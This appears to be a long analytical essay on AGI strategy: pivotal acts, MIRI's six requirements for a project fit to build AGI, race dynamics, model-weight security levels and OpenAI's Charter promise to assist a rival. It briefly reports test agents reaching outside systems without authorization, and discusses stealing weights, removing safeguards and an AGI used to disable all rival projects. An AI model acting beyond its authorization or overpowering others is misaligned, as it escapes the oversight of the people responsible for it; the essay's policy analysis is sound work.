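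Ngo also wondered whether an AI could become much better than people at understanding the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such an AI might write down plans and let humans decide whether to follow them. Yudkowsky accepted that this could be somewhat safer, but he thought the danger came mainly from the difficulty of the task. He argued that a system able to find a plan that saves the world must be extremely good at steering complicated events toward a result, and that people who could not have thought of the plan will struggle to tell what else the plan would do.

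Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how sudden the change would be. In a later conversation about whether AI would pass through sharp thresholds, Ngo expected few of them, because people would fill in for whatever the machines could not yet do. Yudkowsky expected AI to have rather little effect on the economy until it was powerful enough to bypass human industry altogether. If Ngo was right, governments and companies would have years to learn from and respond to increasingly capable AI before anyone needed to do anything drastic.

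The argument for acting alone also assumes that governments will not agree to limit AGI beforehand. Yudkowsky had considered worldwide agreements unworkable since 2001, and this plan reflects that view. A treaty controlling AI chips would achieve much of what melting them was meant to achieve, without requiring an AGI.

### What the intention does to rivals

Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, objected to pivotal acts mainly because of what happens before anyone carries one out. If a laboratory intends to use its AGI to destroy everybody else's chips, its competitors will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and will want to carry out a pivotal act of their own first.

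In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, what the leader plans to do after winning could greatly increase the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap of 0.25, and enmity is low enough for it to be completely safe. If the second team then learns that the leader plans to wreck its equipment after winning, it may come to see losing as no better than a disaster. That would raise enmity to 1 and the risk of disaster from zero to 75%, even though the leader's ability hasn't changed.

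Critch also argued that such a laboratory would need staff willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders for the greater good. Its chief executive would have reason to worry that one of them might leave with the code on a thumb drive and use it against the company. Critch observed with relief that no successful AGI laboratory was then planning a pivotal act, at least not on its own.

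Critch still wanted humanity to change course, but he proposed that many institutions do it together, through what he called a pivotal process. In his example, governments and companies make the internet far more secure and install a network of devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI agents. One country might design the devices while others install them in their own territory. The world would change a piece at a time, and nobody would have to fear that a single company was about to take it over. Critch admitted that this would be very hard to coordinate and did not claim it would succeed.

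Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary these things are. Another commenter pointed out that a non-nuclear pulse weapon probably needs an explosive charge, so the network would amount to a missile system. If it were based in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China, a decision would have to be made about whether to fire.

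Those are serious problems with the example, but Critch's objection to the intention does not depend on whether it would work, a question he had set aside. Even if every possible solution involves force, people are likely to react differently to force that several governments have publicly agreed on than to a surprise attack by a company. Yudkowsky could answer that governments will not agree in time, but he would still have to explain how the company avoids starting the race Critch describes.

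Keeping its plan secret would be difficult for an organization whose sympathizers had been discussing pivotal acts on public websites for years. Other laboratories might also suspect any secretive leading project of planning one.

### Whether small changes could add up

Another objection is that the world may not need one big event. A commenter under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but engineers make power plants safe by adding many layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to the next. The commenter expected developers to want some parts of alignment anyway, because aligned systems would perform better. Such pressures, the commenter thought, might eventually be enough without any event that looked important at the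 time.

This fits Christiano's doubt that capabilities will jump suddenly. If systems improve gradually, people can use each generation to make the next one safer and to watch for problems.

A defender of pivotal acts replied that general lessons about complex systems barely apply to a case as unusual as AGI, and that the lack of any past need for a pivotal act is weak evidence because nobody has built an AGI before. The original post's author was less committed to the idea but thought it usefully forced people to ask whether some project could still destroy the world a few years later, even if every other plan worked. Many plans that sound helpful don't rule this out.

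The power plant comparison is strongest if safe systems can contain an unsafe one. A well-run reactor in France can't stop a badly run one in Ukraine from melting down, and in Yudkowsky's view a single misaligned AI would kill everyone. Layers of protection would help if thousands of aligned AIs were already guarding computer networks and laboratories when a misaligned one appeared. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that a majority of Friendly AIs might be enough, provided the first dangerous AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself. He and the gradualists disagree mainly about whether that condition will hold.

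### Who gets to decide

CEV partly addressed the question of legitimacy, because the AI would have consulted all of humanity. A project that carries out a pivotal act decides for everyone, at least at first, because it chooses the act, the timing, and how much harm to other people is acceptable.

The 2017 plan limits this by leaving the long-run future to humanity. The project is supposed to end the emergency and then let everyone else take their time. But a single act may not keep the danger away. If an AGI melted every GPU, factories could make new ones, and within a few years somebody could try again to build an AGI. The project would have to destroy the factories too, or keep watching them, and it would then be governing an important part of the world economy without anyone having appointed it.

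*Task-directed AGI* acknowledges a version of this problem. The builders of a sovereign face temptation mostly during development, before they have any special power, while the users of a genie face it every time they give an order. Once they had stopped all the other AGI projects, they would own the only one left, and nobody outside could make them switch it off.

A company preparing to destroy the chips that run AI would look like a military threat, because the same chips run banks, hospitals and armies. Governments would probably intervene before it acted. The early plans all assumed that the world would let the leading project proceed, and that assumption is hardest to believe for a project with this aim.

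### What the pivotal act demands of the project

A pivotal act is attractive because it does not require lasting cooperation between rivals, such as keeping to a treaty for decades or trusting a competitor's promise to go slowly. The leader only has to stay ahead until the act succeeds, because that ends the race. Because the AGI only has to do one job, the project can also put off the question of what humanity ultimately wants.

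But the act itself takes time. If it takes P years, the careful project now has to finish before the rival with both the alignment work and the act, so the timing argument becomes

U + D + P < R.

In the first section's example of a project with a three-year lead, the project had an aligned system after six years and the rival had a dangerous one after seven, which leaves one year for the act. If the act takes eighteen months, the rival has a dangerous system for the last six months. A minimal AGI could help by reducing D, the time the alignment work takes. If it cut D from two years to one, the project would have two years for the act. Even Yudkowsky's shortest estimate of the time available, three months, is longer than the median leading model has recently kept its lead, which is about seven weeks.

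This plan also depends more on secrecy than the earlier ones, in which the leading project would lose its advantage if its design were stolen. Here, a thief would get a system built to overpower every other AGI project, and could use it before its makers do. The project has to hide its intentions as well as its code, because anyone who learns of them has a reason to attack first.

The plan requires the most from the people in command, because a task-directed AGI does what it is told and the outcome depends on who gives the orders. DeepMind's founders and Google never settled who would control an AGI. That question would have mattered less if DeepMind had built and launched a sovereign, which would have taken orders from neither side.

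## Six requirements for a project fit to build AGI

A pivotal act would give enormous power to whoever commanded the AGI, so MIRI had to say what kind of project it would trust with that power. In its 2017 outline, MIRI called for an "operationally adequate" project, one that met its standards for command, secrecy, security, purpose, safety thinking and resources. Yudkowsky had written these standards in November 2017, in an informal reply to an AI researcher who asked what a good project would look like. MIRI's staff repeatedly tried to revise the draft but were never happy with the result. In May 2022 they published a lightly edited copy of the original.

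Yudkowsky tended to sort projects into adequate and not adequate, but the researcher had asked for finer grades. So Yudkowsky described "token", "improving" and "adequate" levels for nearly every requirement, and an "excellent" level for some.

| Requirement | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who rejects the whole idea of aligning AGI has power over the project | Everyone in command, including the entire board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
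| Research closure | Staff accept that some code and ideas stay secret, and researchers can get away with not publishing | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what they need for their own work |
| Operational security | Random people can't wander through the building | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders don't praise dictatorship, and they make vague promises to share the benefits | Leaders are committed to something like CEV in the long run, and to doing no great harm in the short run |
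| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants | Somebody who can invent new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

### Command and purpose

Yudkowsky named Larry Page of Google as an example of someone who should not have power over an AGI project. He agreed with Page that it would be wrong to mistreat a mind just because it ran on silicon. But he thought Page expected AGI to be friendly automatically, and would therefore see any attempt to align it as keeping it in chains.

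Even a sympathetic board might change its mind. At the improving level, a contract would transfer control of the code from the board to the researchers who understood alignment, which is roughly what DeepMind's founders had wanted from Google. At the adequate level, the board would not object if the technical leaders had prepared to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tried to release the AI to the public. These arrangements protect the project from a reckless board but do much less to protect anyone from reckless researchers.

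The common-good requirement was partly meant to deal with that. Yudkowsky wanted leaders who cared about people alive today and about a civilization that might spread across galaxies, and who were humble enough to leave some apparently good ideas alone. He thought that if Google or Facebook had consistently behaved like this, they would have worried much earlier about what social media was doing to people's minds.

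In the comments, Mitchell Porter doubted that any small group could hold such power safely, even the US National Security Agency or the UN Security Council. He thought a group with an AGI for stopping dangerous projects would constantly be tempted to use it for something else. Rob Bensinger of MIRI shared his pessimism about any group inclined to give in, so the plan depended on finding people who would resist. A commitment to CEV is poor evidence that someone would resist, since it shows that they agree with Yudkowsky about the distant future, and plenty of trustworthy people don't.

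### Who could lead the alignment work

Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest requirement. In his terms, someone with "ordinary paranoia" guards against each failure they can think of, while someone with "security mindset" looks for a design whose safety rests on a few assumptions, writes those assumptions down, and keeps checking that they are true. An adequate project would have at least one person who could do the latter for AGI, and would let that person decide how the system was built.

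Leaders without this ability may not recognize it in others. Yudkowsky compared this to the essayist Paul Graham's observation that people with no taste in design cannot pick a good designer. Such leaders may hear little difference between a real expert and an executive making empty statements about safety. Yudkowsky therefore expected that persuading another rich person, company or government to start an AGI project would normally produce another project that did not understand alignment.

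He answered that, as of 2017, a project would essentially have to trust either him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, though he added a qualification about Paul Christiano. He recommended that anyone who insisted on trying without them talk to a brilliant computer security researcher before a brilliant machine learning researcher.

This follows from his argument, but outsiders can't check it. If only experts can recognize an expert, a funder has no better reason to believe Yudkowsky than to believe a rival who makes the same claim. The project would also depend on two or three people being right about a problem nobody had solved. By the time MIRI published the document, Bensinger was telling readers that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their own alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on. A leader who admits he can't align a system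 is much safer than one who wrongly thinks he can, but the project would still need someone who can.

Yudkowsky knew that relying on particular people was a weakness. He called this requirement "the real killer" because nobody had written instructions clear enough for others to learn the skill. Nicholas Kross, another commenter, suggested making it a goal in its own right to teach security mindset to a large share of the people who build AI.

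### The dangerous year

The levels for secrecy and security are strict because Yudkowsky thought no project could avoid a dangerous period of at least a year. During that time, the team could not yet align its AGI well enough to protect the world, but someone who removed the safeguards could destroy the world with it. For example, the team might have limited the system's capabilities so that people could inspect its reasoning, and a thief could remove those limits.

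A leak during this year would be fatal no matter how far ahead the project was, because a thief would need only enough time to switch off the safeguards. In the first section's worked example, alignment takes two years, so the project might have to prevent a leak for that long. A well-meaning thief would be nearly as bad as a malicious one, because even a well-meaning thief would face the same alignment problem as the project and understand the system less. If several governments had copies, each would also have reason to hurry because of the others.

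Small risks add up over a period like this. If the chance of a leak were 2% a month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% over one year and 38% over two.

The risk of a leak also depends on how many people know the secret. Yudkowsky was worried about leaks of the code and of any information that would let somebody recreate it within about a year. If each person with that much knowledge has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it during the dangerous year, the chance of a leak is about 3% with 30 such people, 18% with 200, and 63% with 1,000. The real chances are unknown, but this is why he wanted people to learn only what their work required.

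### How lead, secrecy and security depend on one another

Yudkowsky rated a one-year lead as only "improving". If a project needs exactly a year to align its system once that system becomes dangerous, it finishes just as a rival gets a dangerous system, leaving no time for a pivotal act. A two-year lead leaves a year for the act.

But the project can keep that lead only if its rivals don't learn what it knows. Yudkowsky complained that under token secrecy, whenever a researcher wanted to keep an idea private, somebody would object that others would publish something similar six months later anyway. Six months is a quarter of the lead he wanted. The project needs both secrecy and security, because its ideas can leak through researchers' conference talks or through computers that are easy to break into.

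*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a rough estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years at that rate is three halvings, so a project two years ahead in its methods would need about an eighth as much computing power as its rivals to match their performance. A rival that learned those methods would get the same saving without doing the research.

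A careful project also can't fix its weaknesses by merging with another one. Yudkowsky thought the combined project would be only as secretive or secure as the weaker partner. If one laboratory screens its staff as thoroughly as a government agency does, and the other only asks people to sign confidentiality agreements, the merged laboratory would have unscreened staff.

Resources are different, because two teams can combine their money and researchers. A merger can therefore put a project further ahead of everyone else while making its work easier to steal. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers, but their model doesn't include theft. Yudkowsky also listed merging with DeepMind as one way to get an adequate lead, even though he thought DeepMind published too much.

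### DeepMind and OpenAI in 2017

Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that a researcher who wanted to contribute to the common good had "literally zero projects they can join", and that no project was close to meeting the six requirements.

DeepMind did best on resources. It had many excellent people and many tools it had not shared, so he thought it was the obvious candidate for a two-year lead. It still needed to keep more of its research secret and put less effort into kinds of AGI that he believed nobody could align. Page was chief executive of its parent company, so DeepMind seems to have fallen short of even the token level on the command requirement.

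OpenAI had roughly a token level of resources, but Yudkowsky thought it might not have a token level of command, because Musk sat on its board and had apparently wanted, in December 2015, to make even superhuman AI available to everyone. If Musk could sway a majority of the board, OpenAI fell short of that level. He left the board in February 2018, which removed that problem.

Yudkowsky put Facebook's AI laboratory at the "improving" level for resources, and thought the NSA would be at about the same level if it started work on AGI. A commenter called lc thought this overrated the NSA. He argued that its staff do well at tasks such as breaking into a particular brand of router because even a non-technical manager can see whether they have succeeded. But lc, who barely knew how to use PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI, expected to be able to pass off his flailing as groundbreaking research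 to the agency's leaders. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in choosing someone to lead alignment work.

The resource scores soon became inaccurate. OpenAI, which had the lowest, later overtook DeepMind in language models, and recent leads have been far shorter than two years.

Bensinger wrote in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six requirements, and he did not think a secret one existed. If an adequate project ever appeared, he expected MIRI to say so loudly, because money and talent could then go to that project instead of its competitors.

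### Objections to so much secrecy

One reader, CronoDAS, thought secrecy led to groupthink. Each additional person who understands a project might notice that it is about to do something stupid. Losing them is a serious drawback when a mistake in alignment would be as deadly as a leak. In the example above, cutting the number of people who know the whole design from 1,000 to 30 greatly reduces the risk of a leak but leaves only 30 people who can spot a mistake in the design.

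A project could try to publish its work on safety and hide the rest, much as Bostrom suggested. But Yudkowsky thought alignment severely limited how developers could design an AGI, so a detailed explanation of why a system was safe would probably reveal a lot about how it worked.

A commenter called Ofer pointed out that even with perfect security, researchers can quit and join or start a competitor, taking everything they have learned with them. Anthropic's founders had already done this. Confidentiality agreements might discourage people from copying files, but researchers would still remember which ideas worked.

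Readers also asked how a project could find people who keep secrets. According to lc, government clearances mainly screen out likely spies, thrill-seekers and people who break rules, and are a poor guide to whether someone is discreet. He suggested offering an employee in one section a bonus for getting confidential information out of a colleague in another, then seeing whether the colleague reports the questions, merely refuses to answer, or talks.

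Yudkowsky came to doubt that good organization would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said the main obstacle was technical and that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop others from building a deadly AGI soon afterwards. On this view, a project could be trustworthy, secret and secure and still lack an aligned system to use.

### How secure AI companies are now

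Researchers have since defined security much more precisely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and staff at leading AI companies. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The report lists 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

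| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

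Yudkowsky's adequate level is closest to SL4, because a government could defeat either with an exceptional effort. But some of his details were stricter. He wanted the AGI's code in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, while RAND requires complete isolation only at SL5.

The allowance for exceptional effort is hard to reconcile with the dangerous year. A government that believed a project was a year away from an AGI that could destroy or rule the world would hardly treat that project as a routine target. If MIRI also told everyone that this was the good project, spies would know which project to target. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the project would need SL5, which RAND concluded in 2024 was "currently not possible".

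Experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impossible.

There is little public evidence about which security level companies have reached. An older estimate, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at SL2 or SL3 and suggested that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

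More recent sources mostly describe what companies have promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists protection of the weights among their common elements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had promised to secure their weights against criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public security commitments.

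*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Google DeepMind's framework, which recommends security level 2 (SL2) for models that would give significant help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Google DeepMind added that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. Competition probably explains that condition, since strict security slows researchers down and a company that adopts it alone may lose the lead it is trying to protect. Anthropic went further than its competitors by saying it wanted to protect its models from states, but *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* judged that Anthropic was not on track to do so by the time AI was dramatically accelerating AI research.

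The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew about had never become public. RAND also counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral.

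Companies have had less serious lapses too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned about its technology. In April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. Being able to use the model is much less dangerous than having its weights, but Anthropic had meant to control who used it. Several developers' test agents also reached outside systems without authorization in 2026. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that cybersecurity experts blamed sloppy safeguards.

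### Leaks that do not require stolen weights

Yudkowsky's isolated server room had no customers. Today's leading developers pay for very expensive training partly by selling access to their models, so millions of people can query those models over the internet. RAND did not think existing products and standard methods could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

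Competitors can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average was only about 670 exchanges per account, so limiting each account's use, which RAND recommends at SL3, might not have helped much. The three companies had not responded to requests for comment. By September 2026, American security agencies were accusing six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

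Distillation shortens a project's lead over its rivals without giving them the original system, so it would not by itself cause the disaster that Yudkowsky feared in the dangerous year. Anthropic could not measure how much the Chinese companies had gained, although its head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial".

Research ideas are even harder to protect than weights. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so a security team has some chance of noticing when somebody copies them, whereas an employee can reveal an idea in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways ideas could leak, and the experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who say too much at conferences. They mainly recommend dividing up information so that few people know everything, as Yudkowsky had proposed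 in 2017. At the top two levels, this could also mean restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would make it harder to recruit the people who give a project its lead.

Companies are taking the threat from governments more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting from American intelligence. This is a sensible step, because RAND's SL4 calls for people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, but it does not show that either company has reached SL4.

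The highest security levels may require government help. RAND thought SL5 would probably need the national security community, and companies lack governments' classified information about threats. Yudkowsky had expected that trying to get military-grade security would do more harm than good, because he did not trust anyone who could provide it to command an AGI project. He could imagine a government like Iceland's suddenly understanding the danger and sheltering a project, but thought that trying to arrange this would probably make things worse globally. He also dismissed a single global project as unrealistic. Even the token level of his common-good requirement ruled out a project directly answerable to "Trump or Putin". An American company that accepted the president's authority in exchange for the security it needed would therefore fail the common-good requirement in order to meet the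 security one.

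## OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and later promises to slow down

A rival can lengthen a careful project's lead by dropping out. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the promise.

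OpenAI planned to keep up with the leading projects and stop competing only if a suitable one got ahead. It wrote in the same document that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

In the first section's example, a careful project has an aligned system after six years, but its nearest rival has an unaligned one after five. If OpenAI is that rival and drops out, and the next company needs seven years, the careful project wins by a year. But if the next company needs only five years and three months, OpenAI's withdrawal gives the careful project three more months, and it still loses unless OpenAI's researchers and computers can speed up the alignment work.

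The promise would therefore help most in a field with only two serious projects. It might also help before anyone triggered it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that would gladly help the winner has an enmity close to zero, so the leader can take full safety precautions.

### What the promise leaves open

OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival had good values, and it would have a lot to lose by deciding that one did. In 2018 the most likely candidate was DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders had set out to compete with. The promise also does not address the case that worried the early planners most, a careless project in the lead, which OpenAI could treat as a reason to go faster.

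Somebody would also have to estimate the odds. If a project's chance of success is the same each year, it must be above about 29% for success within two years to be more likely than not. OpenAI should therefore stop if the yearly chance is 30%, which gives 51% over two years, but can carry on if it is 25%, which gives 44%. Nobody can estimate a rival's prospects that precisely, especially when the rival keeps its best models private.

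It isn't clear what would count as success, either. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but people can disagree about when a system has reached that point. OpenAI's view has also changed, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". On that view, the arrival of the first AGI, which the promise was meant to prepare for, matters much less.

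The example trigger comes rather late. A project that just meets it has about a 29% chance of succeeding within the first year, again assuming a constant yearly chance. OpenAI would have little time to negotiate an agreement, move its staff and do useful safety work.

The Charter doesn't define "assisting". It could mean lending the other project a few safety researchers, or giving it all of OpenAI's computers, code and money. OpenAI might have to close a profitable product to free up the computers. Sharing everything would also create the security problem that Yudkowsky saw in mergers.

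The promise is hardest to apply when two projects are close. If OpenAI and a careful rival each have a 55% chance of building AGI within two years, each can reasonably think the other should stop competing. If two careful rivals are both ahead of OpenAI, helping one puts pressure on the other. OpenAI could try to bring them together, but it has promised only to assist "this project".

### When companies can afford to cooperate

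A year after the Charter, three OpenAI researchers examined why companies might fail to cooperate on safety even if they all wanted to (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). They described a "race to the bottom", in which companies keep cutting safety work to catch up with one another. The companies may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

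They named five things that make cooperation easier. It helps if companies trust one another and all gain a lot when everyone is careful. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful when the others are not, and gains little by cutting corners when the others are careful. The fifth is that everyone loses heavily if nobody is careful.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company values the possible outcomes like this:

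| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 3 | 1 |

If the rival is careful with probability p, the company expects 4p from being careful and 3p + (1 − p) from cutting corners, so it does better by being careful if p is more than one half. If being the only careful company were worth 0.5 instead of 0, p would only have to be more than one third. But if cutting corners against a careful rival were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would do better by cutting corners however much it trusted the rival to be careful.

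The Charter's promise requires a bigger sacrifice than this. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete to build the best system. But a company that stops competing and assists another project can't easily get its researchers and its position back if that project turns out to be careless. Its possible loss is close to the maximum, so the promise requires a great deal of trust.

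Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first, do not race to the bottom in the same way. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers punish unsafe products. AI companies faced less of this pressure, and the Charter did not add any. They suggested more modest steps, including joint research, outside oversight and rewards for meeting safety standards.

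They acknowledged that AI might be a race without a finish line, in which companies try to stay ahead indefinitely. In that kind of race, a company has many chances to punish or reward its rivals. If progress is very rapid, there may be only one chance, which makes cooperation harder when the stakes are highest.

### The founders' dispute in 2017

Before OpenAI promised to let someone else take the lead, its founders could not agree on which of them should control AGI. By 2017 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares, control the board and be chief executive. He wrote at the time that his control would be temporary.

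Emails from the dispute later came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In September 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk they shared his fear that Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator, so they thought it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

The talks collapsed, and Musk later suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. He left the board two months before OpenAI published the Charter. The founders knew each other well and had started OpenAI for the same stated purpose. If they could not trust one another with AGI, they would probably have found it hard to trust a competitor.

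### Investors and a rival from inside

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* reports that OpenAI capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the non-profit's board. Microsoft could still earn up to $100 billion from that investment, but only if OpenAI kept making money.

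The promise survived on paper. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff, quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, which put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any duty to make a profit. The developer Willison (2026) traced another safeguard, which would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Investors had therefore accepted, at least formally, that OpenAI might stop earning money for them.

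Later investors wanted OpenAI to become a more conventional company. In late 2024, it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt if it did not. By then it also had products, and its customers and thousands of employees would suffer if it stopped competing.

In 2021, Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Askell, who had co-written the paper on cooperation, joined them. Anthropic should have been an unusually good candidate for OpenAI's assistance, because its founders cared about safety and understood the Charter. But its founding also showed that people who had worked together on safety could disagree enough to start competing projects. Anthropic needed its own investors and products, and before long the two companies were selling models to the same customers.

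### The merger approach in November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival during a leadership crisis. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, Reuters and other outlets reported that the directors had asked Amodei whether he would replace Altman and whether Anthropic would merge with OpenAI. He turned down both. Sutskever, who was on the board, later testified that he had been very unhappy about the proposed merger and that other directors had been more open to it.

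A merger would have put OpenAI's resources under a team with a strong reputation for safety, but it would not have been a use of the Charter's promise. The directors did not claim that Anthropic was about to build AGI. The merger would have happened because OpenAI was in trouble and needed a new chief executive quickly.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had no board seat but had offered them jobs. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff work for somebody else, and he returned after five days. A board that tried to keep the Charter's promise would face the same difficulty. If it ordered OpenAI to assist a rival, the researchers could take their knowledge to a third company that had made no such promise.

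### Whether the promise still binds OpenAI

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to become a more conventional business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to parts of the plan and negotiated conditions before letting it go ahead in October 2025. According to Delaware News (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter, and also describes its contents as principles for carrying out the mission.

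Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It cited a lawyer from the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter one of the "key concessions" the office had won. But it concluded that the promise did not legally bind the company, because it was not in the certificate of incorporation. The campaign also asked OpenAI to publish any information about how it would carry out the promise.

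The attorneys general could still object if OpenAI openly abandoned the Charter, since the company has to follow its agreements with them. They would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken this particular promise, because they would have to establish that another project was careful and close to AGI, and then decide how much help OpenAI owed it.

OpenAI published new principles on 26 April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He did not repeat the promise to stop competing or explain why he left it out, though he wrote that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world and would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed.

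OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in late June, so Desmarais (2026) went a little too far in reporting, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the five new principles had become the ones OpenAI emphasized, and its public policy agenda of 3 June named them as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026).

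According to Willison, the clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights at AGI also appeared to end the day after OpenAI published the new principles. OpenAI had once planned for AGI to change its relationships with both its main investor and its rivals. By the end of that month, it had apparently dropped the plan for its investor, and its main statement of principles no longer mentioned the plan for its rivals.

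The non-profit foundation's safety committee can still halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to OpenAI Report Card, an advocacy group's review, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The committee can stop one model without ending the business, so it is more likely to use its power than a board is to invoke the Charter.

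### Anthropic's pause with a lead

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised instead to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not good enough. It dropped that commitment in a new version in February 2026, and would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The timing argument supports this condition, because a pause without enough of a lead lets a less careful company finish first. But the condition also allows Anthropic to keep developing a system that it cannot make safe if a rival is close enough behind.

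Under OpenAI's Charter, a company that is behind would stop competing and help the leader. Under Anthropic's policy, a company that is ahead would pause to make its system safe. Together, these promises could have worked quite well in a race with one careful leader. In a close race, however, no company has a significant lead to give up or a clear winner to help. Because leads have recently been so short, neither promise requires very much.

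### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had promised caution in more general terms for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 over OpenAI's approach to safety. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, Altman and Brockman replied that they did not know when they would reach their safety bar for future releases, and that it was fine if this caused delays.

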